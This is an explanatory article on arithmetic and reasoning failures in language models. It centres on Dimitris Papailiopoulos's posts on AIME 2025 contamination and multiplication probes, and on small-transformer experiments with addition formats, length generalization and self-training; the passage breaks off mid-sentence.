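# Dimitris Papailiopoulos's X posts on arithmetic and reasoning failures in language models

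## Who Papailiopoulos is and why arithmetic is used to test language models

Dimitris Papailiopoulos is a machine learning researcher who studies how language models learn and posts his tests of them on X as @DimitrisPapail. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's faculty page *Dimitris Papailiopoulos* lists him as an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering who works where machine learning, coding theory and optimization overlap. He received his doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin in 2014, spent two years as a postdoc at Berkeley, and co-founded MLSys, a conference on machine learning and computer systems, in 2018. Wisconsin listed him as on leave from fall 2025 to spring 2026. Microsoft Research's profile *Dimitris Papailiopoulos* lists him as a principal researcher in its AI Frontiers lab, but that entry is out of date. According to a notice of 14 September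 2026 on Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* page, the lab has become part of Microsoft AI, a separate and larger organisation within the company. John Langford, one of the lab's founding leaders, left after the move and wrote in *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026) that every other founding member of the leadership team seemed to have come to a similar conclusion. Neither the notice nor Langford's post mentions Papailiopoulos, and it is unclear where he has worked since September.

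Many of his posts are informal probes, small tests of a model without the sampling, controls or write-up of a paper. He has also written at least 100 papers between 2008 and 2025, according to the bibliography page *Dimitris S. Papailiopoulos*. One of them, *Extrapolation by Association* (June 2025), concerns how transformers handle problems longer than their training examples. He uses arithmetic in both his posts and his papers, partly because of how language models produce numbers.

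### How a transformer answers a sum

Most language models are autoregressive transformers, neural networks that write their output one token at a time, with each token depending on all the text before it. A token is a chunk of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as a word, part of a word, a single digit or several digits. Loeber's essay *Everything we know about LLMs doing Arithmetic* gives the example of "483,647". One scheme splits it into seven tokens (six digits and a comma), and another splits it into two ("483," and "647"). Removing the comma changes the tokens again, even though the number is the same.

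The split matters because addition works by place value. If a tokenizer cuts numbers into threes from the left, 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 89012 becomes 890 and 12, and no token in the first number covers the same columns as a token in the second. If it cuts from the right, the final tokens, 567 and 012, line up. Loeber cites *Tokenization Counts*, which tested the leading models of its day and found systematic errors at particular digit positions under left-to-right grouping. Forcing commas into long numbers and grouping from the right improved accuracy by about 14%. In Loeber's own tests of large additions, almost every failure was a single misplaced digit, usually in the thousands place.

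Addition also requires carrying a digit to the next column when a column's sum is ten or more. People add from the right, so they know each carry before they need it. A model that writes its answer in the usual order starts from the left, so to get the first digit right it has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything. For example, 555+444=999 involves no carries, but in 555+445 the units sum to ten, which causes a carry into the tens and then the hundreds, giving 1000. Changing the last digit of the question from 4 to 5 changes the first digit of the answer from 9 to 1.

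Long carry chains are rare in random sums, so they are easy to miss. An incoming carry affects whether a column passes one on only if the column's own two digits sum to nine, as they do in 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs. Another 45 pairs sum to eight or less and never produce a carry, and the remaining 45 sum to ten or more and always produce one. A rule that looks only at the neighbouring column therefore determines the incoming carry 90% of the time. Looking two columns back determines it 99% of the time, and three columns 99.9%. A network that had learned the two-column rule would do very well on random problems but could not determine the first digit of 555+445.

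The number of carries is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. *About the Addition Competition*, a page by the investment firm Paradigm, which hosts the contest, gives the sample problem 0001234567+0009876543. Seven columns in a row produce a carry, but the digits in each add up to ten without an incoming carry, so the neighbouring column is always enough to determine whether a carry arrives. The three-digit sum is harder in this respect.

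Writing the answer in reverse, last digit first, removes most of the difficulty because the model can then work out the digits in the order children learn at school. Loeber reports that training a model this way improved accuracy by about 11% in one paper.

In the rules of AdderBoard, his public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds, Papailiopoulos divides addition into three steps. The network must align the digits, compute the sum and carry for each pair, and pass the carries along. Alignment is not trivial when the problem is written as one line of text. In Loeber's example of three numbers written end to end, the characters at positions 8, 17 and 26 belong in one column and those at 7, 16 and 25 in the next. Papailiopoulos says that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws information from earlier tokens, handles alignment. The feed-forward layers compute the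 per-digit sums, and token-by-token generation passes the carries along, because each digit the model writes goes back in as input. This way of carrying works best when the model writes the answer in reverse, last digit first, because a model that starts with the leading digit has no earlier digit of the answer to draw on.

Trained networks don't have to use the school method. Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, analyzed a one-layer transformer that had learned to add. They found that it processed the digits in parallel, with a separate stream for each, and used different algorithms for different digit positions. They also identified a rare kind of problem that the model handled badly.

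### Why sums make convenient tests

There are 10^20 ordered pairs of whole numbers below ten billion, so anyone with a random number generator can produce a problem that almost certainly nobody has written down before. A calculator is enough to check the answer, with no judgment about partial credit or style. Testers can make the problems harder by adding digits, which Loeber describes as increasing the number of times a model must apply the same rule.

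Long sums also help to distinguish a general procedure from recalled examples. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and a network could store all their sums in a table, so success on two-digit sums is weak evidence that it has learned a general procedure. For numbers of up to ten digits there are 10^20 pairs, too many for any network to store. A model that consistently gets long random sums right must be computing the answers, although the two-column carry rule shows that its method can still fall short of addition.

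Loeber goes further and calls arithmetic "a neat microcosm of more general multi-step reasoning problems." This is plausible as far as it goes, which may not be very far. A sum has a known procedure, no irrelevant information and no decision about what to try next, and most reasoning has all the messiness that sums lack. A model may also fail at a sum because of how its tokenizer cut up the digits, and then the failure tells us little about how it would handle an argument in words. (Loeber's statement that the best models still struggle with simple arithmetic describes an earlier generation of systems.)

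### Answering directly, in steps, or with a tool

Posts about models failing at arithmetic often leave out how the model was answering, and this can matter more than which model it was.

A model can answer an arithmetic problem directly, giving only the digits of the result, which tests what the network can compute internally before each token. It can also use a chain of thought, writing out each carry and other intermediate steps so that later steps can use them. This tests whether the model can follow a long procedure without making a mistake. Finally, it can use a calculator or write a few lines of code. The calculation is then as reliable as the tool, but the model can still miscopy a number, write faulty code or fail to use the tool at all.

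Failure in one condition is weak evidence of failure in the others. Most people cannot multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads but can do it on paper with some care, and would use a phone if the answer mattered. Loeber sets chain of thought and Python aside as well understood because he is interested in whether a network can learn an operation perfectly. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with an invoice cares more about how it performs with those aids. Both priorities are reasonable, but a screenshot of a wrong answer can mislead either reader if it does not show the condition. Many chat products make this problem worse by writing hidden steps or calling tools without the user asking.

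Even when a model clearly fails at direct answering, the cause may be its training rather than a limit of the network. The University of Chicago's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication* reports on a two-layer model that failed completely at multiplication under standard training. The researchers added a second training objective, which rewarded the model for holding the running sum at each step in a form that a simple linear readout could recover. The same two-layer model then reached 99% accuracy without training on a written chain of thought. Its attention patterns had formed a sparse tree for storing and retrieving partial products.

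### Errors over many steps

Chain of thought gives a model many chances to go wrong in a long calculation. If each of *n* steps is independently correct with probability *p*, the chance that all of them are correct is *p^n*. A model that is 99% reliable at each step would complete a 100-step calculation without error about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366). Its chance of having made no errors falls below 50% at step 69. To get all 100 steps right 99% of the time, it would need an error rate of about one step in 10,000.

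All of this assumes that errors are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that. Errors may cluster: a model might make no mistakes on nine problems out of ten, and on the tenth get each step wrong 10% of the time. Its average reliability per step would still be 99%, but it would solve 90% of hundred-step problems instead of 37%. A model may also check its work. If it repairs nine errors in ten and introduces no new ones, its effective reliability per step rises to 99.9%, and it solves the whole problem about 90% of the time. Dependence can also lower the success rate, for instance if steps become less reliable as the text grows longer.

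Loeber's misplaced thousands digit is a small piece of evidence on this point. Independent errors would be spread across the columns, so errors that recur in one column suggest a systematic cause. Tokenization is the obvious candidate, and more care at each step would not fix it.

Some arguments that transformers cannot really reason appeal to compounding error. According to Loeber, *Faith and Fate*, a paper on the limits of transformers, holds that they memorize simple patterns instead of learning the rules, and that their errors compound as problems grow. Loeber replies that changes to the architecture have let models generalize much further than this would suggest. The formula does not settle the disagreement, because it gives only the effect of a certain error rate, and the rate still has to be measured.

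### Longer problems and familiar problems

Length generalization means solving longer problems than any in the training data, such as 12-digit sums after training on sums of up to 10 digits. The rules of addition are the same for every digit, but a network may have learned a method that works only for the digit positions in its training data, which would leave it without a method for the eleventh.

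This failure differs from compounding error, and the two should look different on a graph. If a model handles each column correctly 99% of the time, independently, its accuracy falls gradually, from about 90% on 10-column sums to 82% on 20-column sums and 67% on 40-column sums. If a model cannot generalize in length, its accuracy may be near perfect up to its training limit and then drop sharply. How sharply it drops depends a good deal on the model's design. Loeber describes one method, Abacus Embeddings, which labels each digit with its place within its own number. Models trained with these labels on 20-digit additions scored 97.9% on 100-digit ones, compared with 20% to 30% for earlier models.

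Strictly speaking, measuring length generalization requires knowing what was in the training data. Researchers who train their own small models have this information, as Papailiopoulos and his co-authors did in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*. Outsiders testing a commercial model generally do not, so when its accuracy drops at some number of digits, they have to guess the length of the longest numbers it was trained on.

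Contamination, the presence of test problems or close copies of them in a model's training data, makes recall look like skill. Long random sums are very unlikely to be contaminated. Even if a model had trained on a trillion different sums of two numbers below ten billion, the chance that a new random sum was among them would be one in a hundred million. Competition problems are more likely to resemble training data because people write them in small numbers and often rework older ones. Papailiopoulos raised this concern in his thread on the AIME 2025, an American school mathematics contest.

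Informal probes usually lack several things a reader needs to judge such matters, the first being a large enough sample. If a model fails three sums out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Even if it passes all ten, a failure rate of one in four is still just about compatible with the result. AdderBoard, by contrast, scores every entry on 10,000 random pairs, enough to estimate an accuracy of 99% to within about 0.2 percentage points. It also adds ten edge cases, including the longest carry chains, which random pairs would hardly ever contain.

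A paper would also normally state the exact prompt, the model version and settings, how the problems were chosen, and the results of some comparison condition. Posts tend to omit much of this, and people are more likely to post a surprising result than a dull one. Still, a probe can appear within hours of a model's release, anyone can repeat it, and one reproducible failure is enough to refute the claim that a model always gets something right. Finding out how often the model fails, and why, takes more work.

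## Posts that tested released models, and the replies to them

In February 2025, the day after the first of that year's two AIME exams, Papailiopoulos posted a thread about language models' results on it. The scores came from MathArena, a website that runs models on mathematics contests soon after the problems come out. Each model answers each problem four times, and its score is the share of answers that are right (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, *MathArena*, 2025). The thread survives as an unsigned quotation on a discussion forum. Balunović and colleagues credit Papailiopoulos with two finds of the kind the thread describes, which indirectly supports attributing it to him.

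He had expected the small distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger one, to score barely above 0%, but they scored 25% to 50%. One had only 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and he found it hard to believe that a model that couldn't multiply three-digit numbers could solve these problems. So he asked Deep Research, OpenAI's web-search tool, whether similar problems were already online. It found a Quora question that he judged identical to Question 1. He wrote that "the freaking p-value is too low already" and looked no further.

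The Quora question is to find the bases *b* in which *b*+7 divides 9*b*+7. Nine times *b*+7 is 9*b*+63, which is 56 more than 9*b*+7, so *b*+7 has to divide 56, and the remaining step is to list the divisors. A model could have remembered this or worked it out in a line or two, and a reader can't tell which from a correct answer.

Papailiopoulos asked what the find implied for mathematics benchmarks and for the recent gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for correct answers. He was thinking of GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. He would not rule out that GRPO is "amazing at sharpening memories along with math skills." But he also said he was sympathetic to the reasonable argument that learning from near-identical problems, as opposed to exact copies, is still generalization. He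 firmly concluded only that it is hard to keep test problems out of training data, because practically everything is online somewhere.

He used "p-value" as a figure of speech. To calculate one, he would have needed to know how often a search finds a near-duplicate of an ordinary new contest problem, and an easy opening question is more likely than most to have one. The comparison with multiplication is also weaker than it looks, because a model that fails at three-digit products when it answers directly may still get them right in the long chain of thought it writes for a contest problem.

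### How many of the problems were already online

Balunović and colleagues ran a fuller search with the same tool. They found similar versions of eight of the 30 problems on the two AIME papers, and of one of the 30 on the February 2025 HMMT, a harder university-run tournament. They credit Papailiopoulos with the matches for Problems 3 and 5. The final version of their paper, from January 2026, has the same counts. They describe the matched problems as mostly easier and say they do not affect the overall results. The matches seem to conflict with their statement elsewhere in the paper that vetting by contest organizers ensures that similar problems have not appeared before.

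The matches differ a lot in how much they would help a model. The Quora question would give it nearly everything it needed for Problem 1. The match for Problem 5 is about five-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 5 once, while the contest problem is about eight-digit numbers made from the digits 1 to 8. A model that had memorized the old answer would get the new problem wrong, although it might have learned a useful method.

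*AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025), an essay, goes through the first paper problem by problem but skips Problems 1, 3 and 6 as relatively easy. All three are on the list of matches. Success on them is hard to interpret because a weak model would be more likely to solve easy problems, whether or not its training data included them. Problem 10 is also on the list, yet only OpenAI's models got it right on all four tries. On Problem 5, OpenAI's o3-mini-high made a mistake that does not look like recall. It listed eight sets of four digits that were each supposed to add up to 18, but three of them add up to 17.

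The scores themselves allow a rougher test. These are from Balunović and colleagues' full results, with the two AIME papers combined:

| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 49.2% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 60.0% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 41.7% |

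The eight matched problems make up 26.7% of the 30 on AIME, so the 1.5B model could in principle have got its whole AIME score from them. Even if the 14B model answered all eight correctly every time, it must also have been right on about 31% of its attempts at the other 22. On HMMT, the one matched problem can account for at most 3.3 percentage points of the 1.5B model's 11.7% score, so at least ten of its 14 correct answers were to problems with no known match.

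Even on the AIME, recall alone probably doesn't explain the 1.5B model's results, given its scores by subject. It got 5.3% on the combinatorics problems in the two contests, or four correct answers out of 76. At least three of the matched AIME problems (3, 10 and 25) look like combinatorics. If Balunović and colleagues classed them that way, the model was right on at most four of its 12 attempts at them. The matches could then explain all 24 of its correct AIME answers only if it got every attempt at the other five matched problems right and every attempt at the 22 unmatched ones wrong.

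Near-copies may still have helped the models somewhat. The search may have missed some, particularly in books, in other languages or behind a login, so eight is a minimum. Some of the pages it found may never have been in the models' training data. Balunović and colleagues published every model's responses, so someone could compare results on matched and unmatched problems of similar difficulty. A more direct test would change the numbers. If *b*+8 has to divide 9*b*+8, the relevant difference is 64, and a model repeating the old solution would still give the divisors of 56.

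Balunović and colleagues put the 1.5B model's AIME score at 20.0%, plus or minus 7.2 points. That margin treats the model's 120 answers as independent, but they are four answers to each of 30 problems, so its performance on a new contest is more uncertain than the margin suggests. They also ran the same problems many times, a method from the technical report Papailiopoulos co-wrote on Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning model. For four models, including the 14B and 32B distilled ones, they sampled 100 answers to each HMMT problem and split them into 25 scores, each based on four answers per problem. Each model's scores were close together, so averaging four answers removes most of the random variation from sampling, but not the variation from which 30 problems the organizers chose.

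### Whether reinforcement learning sharpened memories

Readers disagreed about how significant the thread was. One commenter went further than Papailiopoulos and argued that benchmarks select for formulaic problems, because mathematicians publish new and important work as research and tests are left with problems that people already know how to solve. On this view, anyone who judges models by the problems they get right will overestimate them.

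Another commenter pointed out that models without reasoning training do much worse on the same problems, even though GPT-4 had probably seen the same data. The table supports this. GPT-4o scored 11.7% on the AIME, below a distilled model that is presumably a small fraction of its size. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a better comparison because DeepSeek built both on the same base model. R1 scored 70.0%, while V3 scored 25.0%. If having near-copies of the problems in the base model's training data were enough to produce R1's score, V3 should have done about as well.

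I think this disposes of the simplest contamination story, but it does not answer the question Papailiopoulos asked.

 

Reinforcement learning might work by bringing out what the base model had already absorbed, as the same commenter allowed, and V3's low score is compatible with that. The HMMT results are slight evidence against it. R1 also scored about three times as high as V3 on HMMT, where only one near-copy is known. If R1's gain came mostly from sharpened memories of near-copies, it should have been proportionally smaller on HMMT than on the AIME. This argument is weaker if the search missed other near-copies.

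*AI did well on the 2025 AIME* offered the similarity between models' 2024 and 2025 scores as some reassurance. Balunović and colleagues later made the comparison more carefully, using human contestants' scores to adjust for differences in difficulty between years. Most models did 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 AIME than their 2025 results would predict, and QwQ-Preview-32B did nearly 60 points better. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, which is less prominent and so less likely to be in training sets. The 2024 results therefore support Papailiopoulos's general worry about mathematics benchmarks better than the 2025 results he was writing about.

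Later experiments provide a rough test of his concession about near-copies. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports semantic duplicates (problems with the same content in different words) for 78% of the problems in CodeForces, a programming benchmark. When the researchers trained models on duplicates of some benchmark problems, scores also rose on other problems from the same benchmark that the models had not seen in any form. This is generalization, as Papailiopoulos suspected it might be. But another version of the paper, *soft contamination*, adds that the improvement does not typically extend to related benchmarks, so a model could get better at AIME problems this way without getting much better at mathematics.

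### Multiplication without working

Papailiopoulos had tested multiplication himself a year before the thread. In March 2024 he posted a script on GitHub, where his username is anadim (2024), that compares six models: Claude 3 Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and two versions of GPT-4. The script prompts each model for the product of two random numbers and adds "No reasoning, just provide the result." It tests 100 pairs at every length from 5 to 25 digits, or 2,100 products per model, which is a far larger sample than most informal probes have. Anyone can check the prompt and model versions in the file, but it contains no results.

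The script measures relative error rather than counting correct answers. Relative error is the distance between the model's answer and the true product, as a fraction of the true product, and the script caps it at 1. This is useful for models that get almost nothing exactly right, because it still separates near misses from nonsense. But it can mislead readers about what went wrong. An answer of the right length with the first three digits correct has an error below 1%, even if every other digit is wrong. An answer that is correct except for a missing last digit has an error of about 90%.

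A commenter on the script raised this problem and suggested controlling for the length of the answer. The commenter had given the Claude models two 25-digit numbers with only even digits. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote "524" 997 times in a row before it hit the output limit. Claude 3 Opus gave a 50-digit answer of the expected length, but it was wrong. Both count as failures, although only Sonnet had stopped doing the task. The commenter did not control for length but repeated the test on a smaller scale, again with only even digits, and saw a similar pattern of errors across models.

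The script's graph also has a flaw. The code calculates the shaded band around each model's line from the spread of the model's average errors across all lengths, so the band is equally wide everywhere except where it is clipped at 0 or 1. It looks like a margin of error but doesn't show how much the errors varied among the 100 products at a given length.

Less information is available about his other tests of GPT-4. In June 2023 he posted about AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system. *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) announced the system's sorting routines the same month. There is no reliable account of the prompt he used or how many times he tried it, so the post cannot be used as evidence here. The same is true of anything he posted about counting and puzzles.

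### Multiplication tests by other people

Other people's tests show how quickly a claim that models can't multiply goes out of date. In August 2023, *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication* (2023) described a prompt that let GPT-4 multiply three-digit numbers but not four-digit ones. It noted that putting spaces between the digits and writing the ones place first both help, which suggests that some of the difficulty lay in the format. Papailiopoulos's script starts with five-digit numbers, which are longer than the ones GPT-4 failed to multiply in that test.

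In *Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4*, Loeber instead lengthened the problems by varying how many numbers GPT-4 had to combine, from 2 to 24, while keeping each number between 1 and 100. He ran 20 samples at each length, asked for only a number, and counted only exact matches as correct. Results for addition and subtraction were quite similar, although he had expected addition to go better because it is more common. This design tests whether a model can keep a running total, with little of the digit alignment that makes long numbers hard.

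By October 2024, OpenAI's models could multiply longer numbers. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, said in the university's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024) that o1 struggled to multiply numbers longer than nine digits, while the earlier GPT-4o had struggled with four-digit numbers. Deng considers long multiplication a useful test of reasoning because it requires a model to apply what it learned to new cases. He said a high-school student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily extend the method to longer ones.

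The student would also make more mistakes, though. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers by the school method takes 81 single-digit products, before any adding, and two 20-digit numbers take 400. Compounding errors could therefore explain o1's decline even if it had learned the rule. One user's 2025 exchange with o3-mini (high) also suggests that a model can learn the procedure and still give wrong answers. Asked to multiply two 13-digit numbers, the model first responded that carrying out all the steps would take a long time, skipped them and got the answer wrong. When the user told it to follow the algorithm anyway, it got the answer right. This was a single success, but it would be hard to explain if the model had no grasp of the procedure.

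The most recent results come from an informal check that uses seven fixed multiplication problems, from 12 × 12 up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. An earlier round, *Are LLMs any good at mental math*, tested 50 models, and none got all seven right. Five OpenAI models, including o3 and o4-mini-high, tied for first with six, and all five missed the problem with nine-digit numbers. In the 15 June 2026 update to *LLM Mental Math*, which gives each model five tries at each problem, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 scored 35 out of 35. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two other models got 30. Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10.

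This perfect score is limited evidence that the models multiply reliably. The 35 correct answers came from only seven questions, so they are not 35 independent successes, and seven out of seven is statistically compatible with failing about a third of similar products. The numbers also weren't random. People often use pairs such as 1,234 × 5,678 as examples, so the answers may well be in the training data, which is the same problem that Papailiopoulos raised about the AIME. The check also stops at nine digits, and Deng found that o1 began to struggle beyond that length. Random products of 10 to 25 digits, like those in the 2024 script, would show whether the newer models stay accurate on longer numbers.

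## Experiments that trained small models on arithmetic

Researchers who train a model themselves know exactly what data it was trained on, while outsiders testing a released model can only guess. They can also change one feature of the data, retrain the model and measure the effect. But these models are tiny and often trained only on arithmetic, so a result may not carry over to a commercial system.

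*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on addition. Papailiopoulos is the last of its five authors. The researchers trained NanoGPT, a lightweight version of the design behind OpenAI's GPT models, with about 10.6 million parameters and random starting weights. Each character was one token, so the model saw every digit separately. The main task was to add two numbers of up to three digits. There are a million ordered pairs of such numbers. In the main experiments, the researchers trained the model on at most 10,000 of them and tested it on others, so memorizing answers would have been of little use.

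They balanced the training sums instead of picking them purely at random, because only about one random pair in 10,000 consists of two single-digit numbers. Their set of 10,000 included all 100 one-digit sums and 900 two-digit ones, with equal numbers of sums involving zero, one, two and three carries. This balancing improved accuracy in all cases.

### Four ways to write the same sum

The researchers then varied how they wrote the training examples. The table shows the four formats for 128+367.

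| Format | What follows the question | Examples needed | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 495 | Just over 85% accuracy with 10,000 | 13 |
| Reversed | 594 | Sharp rise between 1,000 and 4,000 | 15 |
| Short steps | The digit and carry for each column (5 and 1, 9 and 0, 4 and 0), then 495 | 2,000 | 64 |
| Detailed steps | The digits of both numbers, each column's working (such as 8+7+0=15), then 495 | 1,000 | 281 |

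In the reversed format, the model needs only two digits and a carry at each step. It starts with 8+7=15, so it writes 5 and carries 1. It then computes 2+6+1=9 and 1+3=4, which gives 594, the sum 495 written backwards.

In the plain format, the model has to write the 4 first. For this sum, the hundreds and tens digits are enough to determine it, because 2+6 is 8 and a carry from the units can raise that only to 9. In sums like 555+445, the units matter too. Lee and colleagues prove that any procedure that writes the leading digit first needs access to every digit of both numbers from the start.

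After 10,000 examples, the plain model still did worse than one of the shortcuts described earlier would. The rule that looks only at the neighbouring column for each carry would score about 95% on random three-digit sums, about ten points higher than the model.

Written steps reduced the number of examples the model needed but made each one much longer. A thousand examples with detailed steps come to 281,000 tokens, while 5,000 examples with the answer reversed come to 75,000. Reversing the answer therefore taught addition with the fewest training tokens.

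One experiment gives good evidence that the reversed model added column by column. The researchers replaced the first two digits of its answer with random wrong ones and let it write the third. The third digit was exactly right 81% of the time and never off by more than 1. The model was adding the correct pair of digits and sometimes getting the carry wrong, which was the only information it needed from the earlier digits. In the same test, the plain model got the third digit right only half the time.

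The model still reached full accuracy when the researchers filled the short steps with random digits and carries but kept the final answers correct, though it needed more examples. It had learned to add while ignoring the steps it was trained to write. This is a reason to be careful about treating a model's chain of thought as a record of how it got its answer.

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3, a pretrained OpenAI model, on 1,000 examples in each format. The largest version scored 34% on addition with plain examples, 80.9% with reversed answers and 99.5% with detailed steps. On subtraction, reversing the answer lowered its score from 84.8% to 66.0%. The researchers suggest that the model had to unlearn the usual way of writing numbers. The benefit of reversal is clearest in models without pretraining.

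### Why accuracy rises so suddenly

The reversed model went from failing at addition to doing it perfectly over a fairly narrow range of training set sizes. Lee and colleagues explain this by comparing addition to filling in a table with rows and columns numbered 1 to *n*, where each cell contains the sum of its row and column numbers. In matrix notation, the table is *N*1ᵀ + 1*N*ᵀ, where *N* is the column of numbers from 1 to *n* and 1 is a column of ones. The table has *n*² cells but very little independent information, because it has rank 2, meaning that every row is a combination of the same two patterns.

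An algorithm using only the fact that the rank is 2 can work out missing cells from known ones. In any block of three rows and three columns, for instance, eight cells determine the ninth. If too few cells are known, hardly any block has eight of its nine, and the process stops. Once enough are known, each newly filled cell helps to fill others, and the whole grid is quickly completed. The number of known cells needed grows roughly in proportion to *n*, while the total number of cells grows with *n*².

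The grid for two-digit addition has 10,000 cells. A standard completion algorithm and NanoGPT both began to get almost everything right when about 1,500 of them were known.

NanoGPT can't have been doing matrix completion, despite the striking match. If a number never appears in the training data, its row and column in the grid are empty, and no completion algorithm can fill them. Lee and colleagues left 500 of the numbers below 1,000 out of the training data, and the reversed model still scored 100% on sums that used them. In the grid, 312 and 313 are unrelated labels, but the network's input includes the two digits they share.

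However, the reversed model did not perfectly transfer what it learned about digits from one column to another, as someone who knew the rule for addition would. When the researchers removed every number with a 5 in the units place from the training data, the model correctly answered only 66% of the sums with a 5 there, even though the data still included plenty of 5s in the tens and hundreds places.

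### Lengths missing from the training data

Changing the length of the numbers caused a much more complete failure. A NanoGPT model trained on plain sums of up to seven digits could not add eight-digit numbers. Another, trained on reversed sums of one-digit and three-digit numbers, could not do two-digit or four-digit sums.

The two-digit result is more informative because compounding error can't explain it, since two-digit sums are shorter than the three-digit sums the model had mastered. A more likely cause is that NanoGPT labels each token by its position in the text. In the training data, the plus sign came after one or three digits, but never after two.

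Training on detailed steps did not help a model add numbers longer than those it had seen. When a model trained this way on numbers of up to three digits was given 8465+3541, it began by listing the digits of the first number as 8, 4 and 6, leaving out the 5. The researchers then supplied more and more of the working. Even when the model only had to put the digits of 12006 together, it wrote 1206.

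Lee and colleagues attribute these failures to the model's inability to learn the operation "in all generality." They say it learned a mapping that goes beyond memorization but works only for the lengths in its training data. In slides for a talk about the paper, Lee (2024) called such methods "pseudo" algorithms and asked whether a model could learn a real one from examples alone. Lee added that a model could be given a real algorithm by setting its weights by hand, which is one of the two approaches that entrants to AdderBoard later took.

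One response, described in *Position Coupling* (2024), was to give digits in the same column the same position label. The paper proves that a one-layer transformer using this scheme can add extremely long numbers. However, someone who already knows how addition works has to assign the labels, which solves a good part of the problem for the model. It is also unclear how the method would extend to ordinary text.

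### Training on its own answers

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Cai and colleagues tried to get a standard transformer to solve longer sums without labels of this kind. Papailiopoulos is again the last author. The paper came out in the same month as his AIME thread, but its introduction credits earlier research on self-training and does not mention any posts.

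The method relies on a model's ability to solve problems slightly harder than the ones it trained on. For reversed addition, the researchers first trained a 14-million-parameter model on two million correct sums of up to 16 digits. They then gave it 50,000 problems with 17-digit numbers and added its answers to the training data as if they were correct. They trained the model for 1,500 more steps on the combined data, then repeated the process with 18-digit problems, adding one digit per round. The model reached near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits, although the researchers supplied no correct answers beyond 16 digits.

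This is not strictly length generalization as defined earlier, because by the end the model had trained on very long sums. The result is still impressive, because the model had only its own answers to learn from. The number of digits it could go beyond its training data with over 99% accuracy also grew from round to round, as one would expect if its method was becoming more general.

Either of two differences might explain why this model could take the first step when the 2023 model could not. The newer model had no position labels, and it started with 20 times as many sums as the 2023 model trained on up to seven digits.

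Ordinary addition, with the leading digit first, was harder. Starting from sums of up to ten digits, the model got worse after a few rounds and then collapsed. The researchers noticed that models often drop digits on problems beyond their range, which makes their wrong answers too short. So they discarded answers that were shorter than the longest one in the batch by more than a small margin. With this filter, the model stayed above 98% accuracy on sums of up to 70 digits after 60 rounds, and it generalized to about 75 digits. The filter works without an answer key, but it relies on knowing that harder problems have longer answers.

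To learn multiplication, the models needed written steps, a more gradual increase in difficulty and more filtering. The researchers started with products of numbers of up to five digits each. Going straight to two six-digit numbers worked badly, so they lengthened one number at a time. Without filtering, accuracy on products of two six-digit numbers was only 13.7% after seven rounds.

They then trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of the five agreed on it. On 5-by-6 products, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that survived the vote were correct. The vote works because models that get a long product wrong rarely make the same mistake. But it must also have thrown out more than half of the problems, because with an average accuracy of 31%, four or more models can have been right on at most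 39% of them.

Voting and length filtering together gave near-perfect results on multiplication up to 9 by 9 digits by round 31. A faster schedule, which added several sizes per round, reached 10 by 10 in 19 rounds instead of 41. For addition, the researchers chose the lengths in their fast schedule by checking the model's accuracy against the true answers, which someone using the method in practice would not have.

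### How the errors build up

Lee and colleagues call the collapse of an unfiltered model an error avalanche. Mistakes in the 20-digit answers become training data, which makes the 21-digit answers worse, and then those become training data too. This resembles the compounding error described earlier, but the errors build up over rounds of training instead of over the steps of one calculation.

To test how much error a model can tolerate, the researchers planted mistakes in the data for reversed addition at rounds 5 and 20, then continued for five more rounds each time. The model coped with errors up to a threshold, which was higher at round 20 than at round 5, and failed beyond it. Realistic mistakes, such as a missing digit or a digit off by 1, did more damage than random answers, probably because they have a pattern the model can learn.

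As training went on, the model became less accurate on the 19-digit problems it had originally got wrong, so it was memorizing the wrong answers. It could still do well on longer sums, apparently by treating those answers as exceptions.

The loop also worked on mazes, where the model went from paths of 9 moves to paths of 30, so it is not limited to arithmetic. But someone has to supply the problems and rank them by difficulty, which is easy for sums and mazes and much harder for most of mathematics. The model must also solve problems at the next level at least some of the time. According to Lee and colleagues, it can't do this for multiplication without written steps, so the loop cannot start.

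### Why multiplication resists training

In the University of Chicago study, *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. The model got about 81% of the individual digits right but only about 1% of the whole answers. A 12-layer model did no better.

Both the questions and the answers had their last digits first, the format that had made addition easy. Lee and colleagues had already found in 2023 that reversal did little for two-digit multiplication. The reason is that a column in multiplication needs much more information. In 12×34, the units are 2×4=8. The tens are 1×4+2×3=10, so the model writes 0 and carries 1, and the hundreds are 1×3+1=4, which gives 408. For column *k*, with the units as column 0, the running sum is

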